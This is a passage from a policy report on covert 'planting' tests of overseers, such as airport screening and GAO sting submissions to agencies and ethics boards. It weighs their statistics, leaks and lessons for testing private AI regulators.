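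A tester could also learn more from each plant by having independent judges score Northgate from 0 to 100, instead of recording only a catch or a miss. The score would depend on how severe the planted flaw was and how much of it Northgate identified. At a detection rate of 80%, catch-or-miss results have a standard deviation of 40 points. If graded scores had half that standard deviation, the tester would need only a quarter as many plants to detect a 20-point gap between two regulators, or about 16 each instead of 60. But an average score is not a detection rate, and a regulator could make up for missing a catastrophic flaw by describing several minor ones very well. The judges would also have to agree on the scale before seeing any results.

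The authority could instead accept less certainty, as engineers sometimes do when each item they test is expensive. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, suggests confidence levels of around 70%. At that level, 12 plants without a miss would show a detection rate of at least 90%, which would take Northgate four years. However, a regulator just short of the standard would have a 28% chance of passing. The report recommends the lower level for estimating a system's reliability from that of its parts, so it gives weaker support for using that level to license a single regulator.

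Three plants a year can still reveal a bad regulator, though they are too few to confirm that one is good. If Northgate catches all three, the authority can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is above 37%. But a regulator that truly catches 90% of flaws would miss two or more out of three less than 3% of the time, so two misses are strong evidence that Northgate falls short of that standard. If ten regulators with a 90% detection rate took the test every year, one would miss two or more by chance every three or four years on average. Two misses should therefore lead to an investigation and further plants before the authority considers taking away a licence.

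## Covert tests of airport screening

The US government has run covert tests of airport screening since at least 2002. Most of the screeners, who check passengers and bags for weapons and explosives, work for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). At some airports, they work for private companies under contract to TSA. A screener has seconds to examine an X-ray image and follows procedures that TSA has written, whereas a regulator may spend weeks on a case and often has to decide what to look for. The tests are therefore good evidence about how planting works and what can go wrong with it, but weaker evidence about how a regulator would behave.

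### How a test runs

Most of the public detail comes from *Aviation Security* (2019), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of TSA's tests of its own screeners. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, watched 26 tests at five airports.

Officials first write a scenario that sets out the threat item, where the tester will hide it and how the tester will try to get it through screening. The item may be a gun or a simulated bomb, and the tester may hide it on the body, in a carry-on bag or in checked baggage. Testers pose as passengers, and those from TSA's Office of Inspection also prepare a detailed story about the purpose of their trip.

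Before a test, the testers notify the local police and the airport's federal security director, the senior TSA official there. They do this partly for their safety, since they are carrying what looks like a bomb. Inspection's testers give notice just before they start, so that nobody has much time to pass on a warning. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because news of a test at one checkpoint soon reaches the others.

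TSA counts a detection when screeners recognise the item and keep it out of the area beyond the checkpoint. It does not factor false alarms into its detection rate. When TSA compares rates, it leaves out tests of "enhanced" screening, in which every passenger gets a pat-down, because screeners find more items that way. After a test, the testers meet the screeners and their supervisors to go over what happened. By law, a screener who fails may not do that type of screening again until completing more training.

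A miss may be the fault of a person, a machine or a procedure. Suppose a tester walks through a body scanner with a simulated bomb in one shoe. If the scanner can't detect objects inside shoes, the equipment has failed. If the scanner raises an alarm but the rules don't require a closer look, the procedure has failed. If the rules require a search and the screener skips it, the screener has failed, and this is the only one of the three failures that retraining would help fix.

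TSA's Security Operations office, which also runs tests, further divides screeners' mistakes by whether the screener didn't know the procedure, performed it badly, or didn't think it was important. Testers found these causes hard to tell apart. GAO watched them explain numerous failures, and in most cases they chose the same cause by default after ruling out the other two. TSA clarified its definitions in 2020. But testers can see that an item got through much more easily than they can tell why, so published explanations of misses are less trustworthy than reports that the misses occurred.

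### The Inspector General's tests

Staff of the independent DHS Inspector General test TSA from outside the agency. Roth (2016) told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that they had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. The Inspector General publishes the kinds of weakness the tests find, but the detection rates are classified, so the percentages that newspapers quote come from leaks.

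In 2015, the Inspector General's auditors tested TSA's full-body scanners, the software that picks out suspicious objects in the scans, and the screeners who follow up. John Roth, then Inspector General, told a Senate committee that the results were consistent across all eight airports tested, which varied in size and included some with private screeners (Roth, 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and blamed technology, procedures and human error. The auditors had managed to smuggle items through without special knowledge or training.

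Roth did not give a failure rate. Earlier that year, in June, ABC News had reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, citing officials briefed on the results. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* later described the failure rates in that round as "extremely high", which is consistent with ABC's figure but does not independently confirm it.

If the leak is right, the screeners detected 4% of the items, which is too few to plausibly blame on bad luck. This doesn't mean they miss 96% of all weapons, because the leaked total doesn't show what the auditors hid or how they hid it. A test of one difficult method of concealment would be weak evidence of how often screeners miss an ordinary gun in a bag.

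The next round of checkpoint tests, in 2017, covered 20 airports. The one-paragraph public summary of the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) lists weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and mentions eight recommendations. That November, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. Its source, an unnamed person familiar with the report, confirmed only that the figure was in the right range.

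The leaked failure rates, 96% in 2015 and 80% in 2017, are poor evidence that screeners improved, even if both are accurate. The fall would mean that screeners were catching nearly five times as many items if the tests were comparable, but the 2015 tests concentrated on body scanners, while the 2017 tests looked at checkpoint equipment and screeners more generally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screeners always catch 5% of items on the body and 35% of items in bags. A test that used only items on the body would give a detection rate of 5%, and a test split evenly between the two would give 20%, without any screener getting better.

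### The dispute over the 2025 tests

A more recent round of tests led to a dispute about who could see the results. On July 8, 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule that made most passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints. TSA had introduced the rule several years after Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a 2001 flight to Miami. According to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026), DHS argued that new technology and other layers of security would keep passengers just as safe, and that the change would shorten queues.

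Seven weeks later, on August 26, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem a "seven-day letter", a rare urgent notice, about a finding from covert checkpoint tests. The finding is secret. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that most of TSA's full-body scanners cannot scan shoes and that Noem's office had responded by raising the finding's classification. A DHS spokesperson denied that Noem had ignored the finding, according to The Daily Beast's summary of the Journal's report, *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*.

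More is documented about the restriction on the finding than about the finding itself. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* draws on letters from Inspector General Cuffari that describe a DHS memorandum of September 18. DHS made the finding Top Secret and limited it to 13 people Noem had chosen: seven DHS employees, three members of Congress, two of the Inspector General's staff and one person in the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders were not among them, so Cuffari's staff could not discuss the problem with the agency that would have to fix it. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction and later wrote that she had not.

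Cuffari issued the final report on November 1. Federal law and DHS policy gave the agency 90 days to state whether it agreed and what it would do, but it had not responded by the deadline of January 30, 2026. Noem told Congress under oath that all the recommendations had already been carried out, but Cuffari wrote to TSA on March 4 that his office had received no evidence of this, "written or oral". President Trump announced Noem's dismissal the next day, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month.

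On April 3, Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that TSA withdraw the shoes-on policy until it had fixed the problem and the Inspector General had tested the fix. The policy was still in force, and TSA had not responded to the report. In her letter, included in her office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, Duckworth notes that Ha Nguyen McNeill, TSA's acting head, had testified under oath to reading the final report in November and agreeing with it. This is hard to reconcile with TSA's exclusion, unless McNeill read a version without the Top Secret finding.

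None of these accounts gives a detection rate. DHS may have had good reasons to keep the details from potential attackers, but those reasons don't explain why it would keep them from TSA. The tests apparently found a serious weakness within weeks of the policy that created it, but the official responsible for the policy could decide who learned about the weakness. An outside tester needs the power to deliver its results directly to whoever can fix the problem.

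### How well TSA tests itself

TSA runs many more tests than the Inspector General, and GAO analysed about 12,000 of them from the 2017 fiscal year. Some were local tests, in which TSA staff tested screeners at their own airports. Headquarters teams then travelled to airports and repeated some of the scenarios. If the local tests were really covert, the two sets of results should have been similar.

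The two sets of test results were comparable for checked baggage but not for checkpoints. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three of the six-month periods that GAO examined, and the gap was larger than TSA's own rules allowed. The size of the gap is secret. One plausible reason for the difference is that baggage screeners never see the tester.

GAO's staff found two ways screeners might recognise a local test. At one airport, they saw the official in charge of testing stand at the checkpoint during the tests, which was routine there. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often knew about a test because the airport used the same bag every time. Recognition may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams built their own fake bombs from a standard kit and whatever else they could buy, so some of their bombs may have been easier to find.

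TSA had seen this problem in 2015, when a contractor repeated the airports' tests and the screeners did worse, but it kept sending the local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. The managers who ran the local tests were also responsible for the screeners' results.

In the 2018 fiscal year, TSA began to judge airport directors partly on whether the results of local covert tests matched those from headquarters tests. This gives directors a reason to keep local tests secret, because inflated local scores count against them. But directors could also make the results match by warning screeners about the headquarters tests, so the rule works only if those stay secret too.

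After GAO's review, TSA concluded that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis. In December 2018 it stopped using headquarters tests to check local ones. In March 2020 it began Index Testing, a programme that used specially trained testers, standard threat items and a sample of airports chosen to represent the country. GAO has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented.

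TSA's Office of Inspection had improved its methods in 2016. It hired statisticians and engineers, chose airports at random within each size group, and stopped testers from returning to an airport too soon. It also discarded results from screeners who had faced the same item before. It ran 280 tests of one scenario involving bombs in carry-on bags, enough to estimate a detection rate to within about 6 percentage points if the tests were independent. GAO reviewed two reports from the new process and found them sound.

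#### Choosing what to plant

Testers learn little from even a well-run test if they plant the wrong things. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in the 2017 fiscal year involved the lanes for PreCheck, which gives lighter screening to passengers whom TSA considers low-risk. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 had listed 20 possible attacks through those lanes. Officials told GAO that they chose scenarios mainly by professional judgment and did not consult classified intelligence. They wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures, especially those that screeners often got wrong.

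The Office of Inspection worked with intelligence agencies and chose to test only attacks that could kill people. It also preferred not to spend money testing weaknesses it already understood. These choices make sense for discovering new problems, but they make the detection rate a poor measure of everyday screening.

Covert tests of airport screening can have different aims, and mixing them makes the results hard to interpret. Simulating the most likely attacks shows how exposed airports are, while planting a wide range of violations shows which procedures screeners neglect. Measuring whether screening is improving requires repeating the same tests. In 2019, TSA agreed to base its test scenarios on formal risk assessments.

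### Warnings to screeners

Screeners can learn of a covert test from other staff. Between August 2003 and May 2004, staff at San Francisco International Airport tracked the Inspector General's testers on foot and with surveillance cameras, and warned checkpoint personnel when a tester was approaching. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that local managers from both TSA and Covenant Aviation Security, the private company that employed the screeners, had told staff to do this. The managers ordered staff to stop in May 2004, and TSA began investigating only after a Covenant screener complained in a letter that November.

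This is an uncomfortable precedent for testing private overseers. TSA was supposed to supervise Covenant, but its local officials helped the company's screeners pass the covert tests. The officials may have felt that a failure would reflect badly on them too.

A warning spread much further in 2006, when the Inspector General was testing access controls at 14 airports. TSA emailed staff around the country under the heading "Notice of Possible Security Test". The email described a couple who carried fake identity documents, used boarding passes with altered dates and tried to place bombs on aircraft. It said the woman was white but her ID photo showed an Asian woman.

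The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reproduces the email and traces it through TSA's archives to April 28, 2006. Defense Daily gives the same day but the wrong year, 2008. The testers were in Jacksonville, the third of the 14 airports, on April 27 and 28, 2006.

The warning began with security staff at airports and airlines. TSA's communications office then sent it to about 388 people. A senior TSA official recalled it after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already received it, including four who worked at airports still on the testers' list. He and several other senior officials knew about the email but did not tell the Inspector General.

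TSA denied that it had meant to tip anyone off. It said that the duty officer thought impostors might be posing as government testers, and that others had spread the news first. The Inspector General rejected this explanation because nobody at TSA had alerted the FBI, the air marshals or TSA's own intelligence staff, which one would expect them to do if they feared a real attack. The recall also suggests that the senior official understood the problem.

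TSA's failure to report the leak was arguably worse than the email. If TSA had reported it, the Inspector General could have changed the testers or their methods before visiting the other 11 airports. Testers should expect some leaks and make them easy and safe to report, so that they can throw out the affected results.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection tests X-ray operators without a human tester. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the operator flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records a catch. If the operator lets the bag through, the software records a miss.

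GAO describes the technique mainly as a training tool, and some airports combine its results with those of covert tests to decide what further training each screener needs. It also tests screeners continuously. If an operator looks at 1,000 bags per shift and the software inserts a threat into one in every 200, the operator will face five planted threats a shift, or 1,000 in a year of 200 shifts. That is easily enough to measure an individual's detection rate, whereas sending 1,000 undercover passengers to test one operator would be impractical.

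Frequent planting may also help operators stay alert. Real bombs are so rare that an operator could work for decades without seeing one, and people in laboratory experiments are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Projected threats give the operator immediate feedback on misses and, as in Rahman's contract, a reason to look carefully at every bag.

Projecting images of threats into bag scans tests only one step of screening. An operator may spot every projected gun while a colleague fails to search the flagged bags. Projection also can't reveal that a body scanner is unable to see into shoes. If the software reuses the same pictures, operators may learn to recognise those pictures rather than threats in general. Covert tests with real objects are still needed to find out whether the whole checkpoint works.

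TSA was slow to use such data. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* says GAO found that some airports' results from assessments of X-ray operators, apparently threat image projection, were missing because of incompatible software and because the machines could not upload data automatically. TSA had not analysed the results it did have for national trends.

### Whether testing has improved detection

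The clearest official comparison over time concerns checked baggage. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations*, told Congress that TSA had spent $540 million on baggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training between the Inspector General's 2009 and 2014 tests. The later tests found no improvement. This is only one comparison, and its details are classified, but it suggests that detection does not necessarily improve when an agency is told about a problem and spends money on it.

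Covert testing contributed to at least one improvement by identifying a specific difficulty in screening. TSA examined the results of several kinds of covert test and found that X-ray operators struggled to interpret certain types of object. In 2016 it tried out new procedures at several airports. Passengers had to take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags, and screeners searched bags in a more targeted way. The new procedures raised detection in the trial, and TSA introduced them nationwide.

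According to a GAO finding cited by HSToday, TSA identified 62 risks from covert tests and reports of new threats between May 2015 and June 2019, and changed its training in response to 56 of them. These changes show effort, but they did not necessarily improve screeners' performance.

Other problems remained open for years. In 2015, TSA set up a central process for fixing weaknesses, and the Office of Inspection referred nine to it, three of which concerned passenger or baggage screening. By September 2018, TSA had closed only one of them. It did so after two years, because the office responsible had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years, and three of them had waited four months or more for anyone to take responsibility. TSA pointed out that some fixes required new technology and that it had introduced temporary measures in the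 meantime. Nearly two years after the 2017 tests, TSA had also completed only one of the Inspector General's eight recommendations.

Under deadlines TSA adopted in 2019, an executive committee has 60 days to assign each weakness to an office and agree on a plan. TSA reviews progress every quarter. This should reduce delays, but only another test can show whether a fix works. The Office of Inspection sometimes retests fixes, and a bill printed in the Congressional Record (2019) proposed that TSA report the results of retests to Congress.

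The public cannot reliably compare results across the Inspector General's checkpoint tests of 2015, 2017 and 2025, because the tests examined different things and the only published rates are two leaked figures for the first two rounds. The official statements alone show that screening had serious weaknesses each time, but they provide little evidence that testing by itself made screeners better at finding weapons.

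## Undercover submissions to government agencies and private reviewers

Most regulators work from documents rather than X-ray images. To test them, GAO has sent fictitious complaints, licence applications and research plans to public agencies and private reviewers. Journalists have tested the companies that certify medical devices in Europe the same way. These overseers can question applicants, and their work is closer to what a private AI regulator would do than airport screening is. But a fictitious applicant needs a name, papers and sometimes premises, and none of these tests involved more than about two dozen submissions.

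### Complaints about unpaid wages

The US Department of Labor's Wage and Hour Division enforces federal rules on minimum pay, overtime and child labour, and prioritises investigating workers' complaints. In July 2008, GAO told a House committee that the division had wrongly rejected some complaints because employers had given it incorrect information. The committee asked GAO to find out whether these were isolated cases.

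GAO's staff made up ten complaints and took them to district offices around the country, posing as workers and sometimes as employers. Every complaint alleged a violation of a law that the division enforces, so the test measured the division's response to a reported violation rather than its ability to detect one.

Gregory Kutz, who led the investigation for GAO, said that the division mishandled nine of the ten complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). One caller, posing as a meatpacker, reported children using heavy machinery at a California company, and four months later officials had not begun to investigate. Another, posing as a convenience store clerk, left seven messages about a missing paycheck and never got a call back. When GAO ended the test, the division had not started work on three cases, one of them nearly five months old.

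In another case, a division employee told the caller that the division could not help because the tax authorities said the employer was too small for the law to apply. The employer was fictitious and had never filed a tax return. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats also pointed out that the division's staff don't have access to tax data. If the employer had been real, the caller would probably have believed the excuse.

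GAO found that the division never entered five of the ten complaints in its database, although its policy required it to record all reasonable complaints. The records listed two of the ten as successfully paid, even though the workers did not exist. One region told staff not to record their work on small cases in which the employer refused to pay, which made the division look better at resolving these cases than it was.

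GAO also took a statistical sample of real cases that the division had closed in fiscal year 2007. The sample allowed GAO to estimate how often investigators did poor work, but it left out complaints that staff never recorded. GAO could detect unrecorded complaints with its fictitious calls, though ten calls were too few to show how common the problem was. Complaints that reached the database and an investigator seem to have been handled better, which suggests that the worst problem was at intake.

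The findings spurred the Labor Department to hire 250 more inspectors, according to the trade magazine ISHN. More inspectors should shorten the delays, but would not necessarily get the staff who answer the phone to record complaints. GAO separately urged the division to reassess how it records complaints.

### Licences for radioactive materials

Hospitals and industrial companies need a licence to possess many radioactive materials, which terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licences in some states, and state governments issue them in most. The NRC sorts quantities of material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. GAO has tested the licensing system three times.

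GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes the first test, in 2007, in which investigators obtained a genuine licence in the name of a business that existed only on paper. Afterwards, the NRC told licensing staff to stop presuming that applicants were acting in good faith. It also updated their checklists and set up systems to track category 1 and 2 materials and verify the licences for them. It chose not to extend these systems to category 3.

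In the first half of 2015, GAO ran a second test to probe that gap, submitting three applications under different company names, two to state governments and one to the NRC. This time it leased vacant premises for each company. Each application asked for a category 3 source just below the category 2 threshold, so the stricter controls would not apply.

The licensing checks worked in two of the three cases. In the third, a state official accepted the company's assurances that it would build facilities, hire qualified staff and write safety procedures once it had the licence, according to the Exchange Monitor. The company had done none of this when the state approved its application. GAO then altered the licence and placed orders with two sellers. Together, the orders would have given GAO twice the quantity the real licence allowed, enough to reach category 2. White (2016), a health physicist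 at the NRC, emphasised in the agency's reply that only one of GAO's three attempts had succeeded. But the orders also tested the sellers, who did not catch the altered licence.

The third test targeted sellers directly. From 2020, GAO set up five shell companies with websites in four states and forged licences from images it had found on the internet, according to the NRC. It rented no premises and applied for no licences. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two US sellers supplied it with category 3 material. The failure was in the rule, which the sellers had not necessarily broken. World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud* explains that sellers of category 3 material had to obtain a copy of the buyer's licence but did not have to check independently that it was real.

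These three rounds cannot show whether licensing has improved, because the first two tested how an office judges an applicant and the third tested whether a seller would notice a forgery. They do show that a known weakness remained, since GAO used an altered paper licence in its second test and a forged one still worked years later. A tester can show that a weakness remains with very few cases by retesting it.

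### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

GAO's most recent tests involve the federal Marketplace, the website where people in more than half of US states can buy private health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, subsidises people on low and middle incomes by paying part of the premium directly to the insurer. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results for 20 invented people.

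In October 2024, GAO applied for health coverage for four of its 20 fictitious people for November and December. It gave Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. Two of the applicants used the website, and two telephoned an insurance broker. The Marketplace approved all four and paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them. GAO then applied for 2025 coverage for all 20. The Marketplace approved 19, and in September 2025 it was still paying more than $10,000 a month for 18 of them.

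Press counts of these applicants differ. The Washington Examiner's *Watchdog signed up for fraudulent Obamacare plans with ease* (2025) reports that 23 of 24 applications succeeded, which is right if success means initial approval in either year. If only the 18 still active in the second year count as that year's successes, the total is 22 of 24. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) calls the 20 applicants for 2025 "other" people, which would make 24 in all, but GAO invented only 20 and used four of them in both years.

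The two failures are also weak evidence that anyone detected a fake. In one case, a broker stopped replying and GAO gave up. In the other, the Marketplace cancelled the policy because the applicant had not sent proof of citizenship. GAO does not report that anybody realised either person was fictitious.

The first four cases show where the checks failed. The two website applicants failed an automatic identity check, as GAO expected, but passed after sending in forged documents. The brokers' systems flagged the false Social Security numbers, but the brokers phoned the Marketplace's call centre and got the applications through. CMS had begun requiring verifiable numbers on brokers' applications that month. In one case, the Marketplace wrote that it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents he had submitted, although GAO had not submitted any.

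Some of the 2024 approvals are weaker evidence of a problem. The Marketplace lets people start coverage while they gather missing documents, and GAO applied so late in the year that the deadlines for those documents fell after the coverage had ended. A real applicant with missing documents would have been treated the same way. The 2025 results are stronger evidence because the Marketplace had had much longer to follow up by September.

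The House Ways and Means Committee's press release *New Watchdog Report Confirms Significant Structural Failures Enabling Widespread Obamacare Fraud* (2026) converted the results to percentages, stating that the Marketplace had approved 100% of fake applicants in late 2024 and that 90% continued to receive cover in 2025. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the first is based on four fictitious applicants. Even if GAO had picked its methods at random, four approvals out of four would be compatible with a true approval rate of 40%. GAO warns that readers cannot generalise from its fictitious applicants to everyone who enrols.

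The covert test measured how often fake applications got through, which doesn't show what share of all enrolments are fake. To look for real abuse, GAO searched the enrolment records and found likely unauthorised changes by brokers or agents in about 160,000 applications for 2024, or 1.5% of the total. Seto Bagdoyan, the GAO director responsible, said that even this showed "indicators of potential fraud" rather than its extent, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Obamacare enrollment fraud?* Some conservative analysts have put unauthorised enrolments that year in the millions, which the covert test can neither confirm nor rule out.

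The test also included no genuine applicants, so it could not measure how often the Marketplace turns away people who are entitled to help. This matters once an agency tightens its checks. CMS had suspended about 850 brokers by October 2024 over suspected unauthorised enrolments, and later reinstated all of them. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* (Appleby, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had cancelled about 760,000 people's enrolments in an anti-fraud drive and had since restored some of them, but had given few details of its method. A reinstatement doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, but so many reversals suggest that false alarms were a real problem.

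The enrolment period that GAO used in 2024, which let people on low incomes sign up using self-reported income, ended in August 2025. GAO reported in its July 2026 follow-up that CMS was still exploring further controls for the 2027 plan year and had not decided on any. GAO had obtained similar results with fictitious applicants for 2014 to 2016, so the gap remained despite tests spanning a decade.

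### Three ethics boards and one protocol

The closest precedent for testing private AI regulators is GAO's 2009 test of private ethics boards. Before researchers in the US can try most new drugs or medical devices on people, an institutional review board must approve the protocol, the detailed plan of the study. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that volunteers will give informed consent. Universities and hospitals run many of these boards. Others are independent companies that charge for reviews, and a company planning a trial can choose among them.

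Members of Congress worried that companies were shopping for quick and cheap approval. The House committee that requested the test had been investigating since 2007, when it learned that one independent board had let an antibiotic study continue without examining reports of fraud.

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes how GAO invented a medical device company whose only address was a mailbox, and a researcher with a forged medical licence and a made-up career. The company's product was a gel that surgeons would leave inside women after an operation to aid healing. GAO wrote the protocol from material on the internet, left parts of it vague, and gave the gel several features that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as signs of a "significant risk" device. Katsnelson, in *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, adds that the investigators modelled the gel on a real product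 that the FDA had withdrawn from the market because it harmed patients.

GAO searched online for independent boards and chose three whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome than other boards'. It dealt with them only by email and fax. One board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved the study. The other two did not, and GAO has not named them.

| | Coast IRB | Second board | Third board |
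|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Unanimous approval | Extensive objections, no approval | Unanimous rejection |
| View of the study | "probably very safe" | "awful" and a "piece of junk" | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
| What it asked for | A consent form in simpler language | Results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned | The diagram for recording incisions, and details of timing and locations |
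| Questioned the researcher's CV or licence | No | No | No |

These opposite judgments are the most striking result of the test. The manager of the second board worried that the gel could cause infection or even sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Coast's members had reviewed essentially the same plan without asking for evidence that it was safe. Real studies rarely allow such a comparison, because a company normally needs only one board's approval. A tester can send the same study to several reviewers and see how much the outcome depends on which one the applicant picks.

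#### The claim of FDA clearance

Coast's minutes, which GAO obtained afterwards, help explain the approval. GAO had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale because it was equivalent to an existing product. Coast's members took this as evidence that the gel needed no further risk assessment. They did not check the claim, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

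The mistake also kept the FDA out of the decision. If a device poses a significant risk, its maker needs the FDA's permission as well as a board's approval before starting a trial. Otherwise, the board's approval is enough. Because Coast accepted the false claim, it did not consider whether the device posed a significant risk.

Kutz's testimony mentions the clearance claim only in connection with Coast, so GAO may not have made it to the other boards. If it didn't, that may partly explain why their verdicts differed from Coast's. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Coast also approved the study without seeing the animal tests that the protocol cited.

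#### What the refusals show

The protocol contained two kinds of planted violation: the study was unsafe, and the people proposing it were impostors. Two of the three boards caught the safety problems, but none detected the impostors. Coast asked for proof that the researcher was licensed but accepted GAO's forgery. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes Kutz on this point: "No one caught the fact that it was a bogus study."

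Experts disagreed about whether a board should have caught the scheme. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran another independent board, told Relias Media that uncovering something so elaborate would have been "a stretch of the imagination". Marjorie Speers, who headed the main body that accredits ethics boards, replied that boards accredited by her organisation are supposed to check researchers' credentials, and that some visit the sites. None of the three boards in the test had this accreditation.

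They also disagreed about the sector. Khin-Maung-Gyi, whose company was taking over some of Coast's studies, saw "one bad apple" in a system that worked. Speers thought some hospital and university boards could have made the same mistake. One approval from three boards is consistent with either view. Even if GAO had chosen the three at random, the share of all boards that would approve such a study could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

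The two refusals also do not prove that those boards would stop a capable fraudster. The boards asked so many technical questions that GAO's investigators, who had no medical expertise, could not answer them and withdrew. A company with scientists could have invented animal data and drawn a convincing diagram.

#### A fake board

In a second part of the investigation, GAO created its own ethics board, Maryland Hause, and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) through an online form. The board's president was a three-legged dog called Trooper, according to a statement at the hearing reported by Medical Device Daily (2009). HHS gave the board a registration number and listed it in a public directory.

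GAO then advertised the board as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" Six real companies responded. One sent in a protocol and asked the board to approve an additional clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. The trial was privately funded and did not involve FDA-regulated products, so Maryland Hause could have approved the new clinic without registering with anyone. GAO told the company it could not help and destroyed the documents.

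GAO's fake device company also applied for an "assurance", a declaration that researchers must file with HHS before they can receive federal money for studies on people, and named the fake board in its application. HHS approved the application, although the law requires it to consider whether the named board is adequate. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true. They also said they would not consider more scrutiny worthwhile even with more staff, because anyone who lied would probably be caught when applying for money.

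That defence left out another use of the assurance. GAO put its number on the fake company's website, and staff at one of the boards that refused the protocol said it had made the company look credible. By not checking the form, HHS had therefore made the ethics boards' job harder. A government that licenses private regulators would face the same risk if it granted licences on paperwork alone, and an application from a fictitious regulator would be a cheap way to test for it.

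#### Coast's reply and closure

Coast discovered the deception about four months after approving the study, when the House committee asked it for documents. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, testified on March 26, 2009 that the company was the victim of an "elaborate scheme". Coast accused GAO of extensive mail and wire fraud, and of breaking Virginia law by forging a state medical licence. Its lawyers also argued that the investigation violated the constitutional separation of powers. Congress and GAO maintained that the investigation was within their authority. No court appears to have decided the matter. Anyone who wants to test private AI regulators in this way would need clear legal authority first.

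Dueber also argued that the test was unnecessary. Coast said it had never been defrauded by a real trial sponsor, and that no patient in a study it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Dueber said the company had spent more than $100,000 on its defence and laid off at least five people to pay for it. He thought Congress should have called the industry together to discuss what needed fixing. But he also told the committee that Coast had changed its procedures to verify licences and companies, which suggests the test achieved something such a meeting might not have.

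Coast's clean record proved little, since a board that does not check for fraud will rarely find any. The FDA had already warned Coast in a March 2008 letter about breaches of its rules on expedited reviews.

After the test, the FDA examined how Coast had handled the study and listed five violations, including failures to determine whether the risks were reasonable and whether the device posed a significant risk. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrolment in existing ones. Koustas (2009) reports in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* that several important customers then left and that the company announced in April that it would close. About 300 ongoing studies and 3,000 researchers faced disruption.

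One planted case therefore led a company to close within about a month of the hearing. The FDA's findings concerned what Coast had done with the study, which makes them better grounds for action than Coast's failure on a single test. Still, the closure harmed people who had no part in the failure. A government that relies on private reviewers needs a plan for moving their work elsewhere before it starts testing them. The publicity also reached boards that GAO had not tested, and Kutz said some of them called him for advice on whether they were doing enough.

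### Medical devices in Europe and the Energy Star label

European law gives private companies an even larger role in medical devices. Makers of riskier devices must get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, and a certificate from any notified body lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the European market.

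In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant. Their paperwork described a metal hip with faults like those of implants that manufacturers had withdrawn for harming patients. They reported finding a notified body that was prepared to approve it. The Implant Files, a 2018 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, described how a Dutch television reporter had presented netting from a bag of mandarins to notified bodies as a mesh for use in surgery on women. Some of them indicated that they could certify it.

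Both tests targeted technical judgment more directly than GAO's forged medical licence did, because the product itself was the planted violation. Their weakness is that they drew only encouraging words, not a certificate, from companies that wanted a client's business. A careful notified body might sound welcoming at first and find the fault later, whereas Coast's vote was a final decision.

GAO's 2010 test of Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, led to a clearer reform. GAO submitted 20 fake products from four invented manufacturers. The programme certified 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on gasoline, rejected two, and did not respond about the other three. For most products, the programme had relied on manufacturers' own claims.

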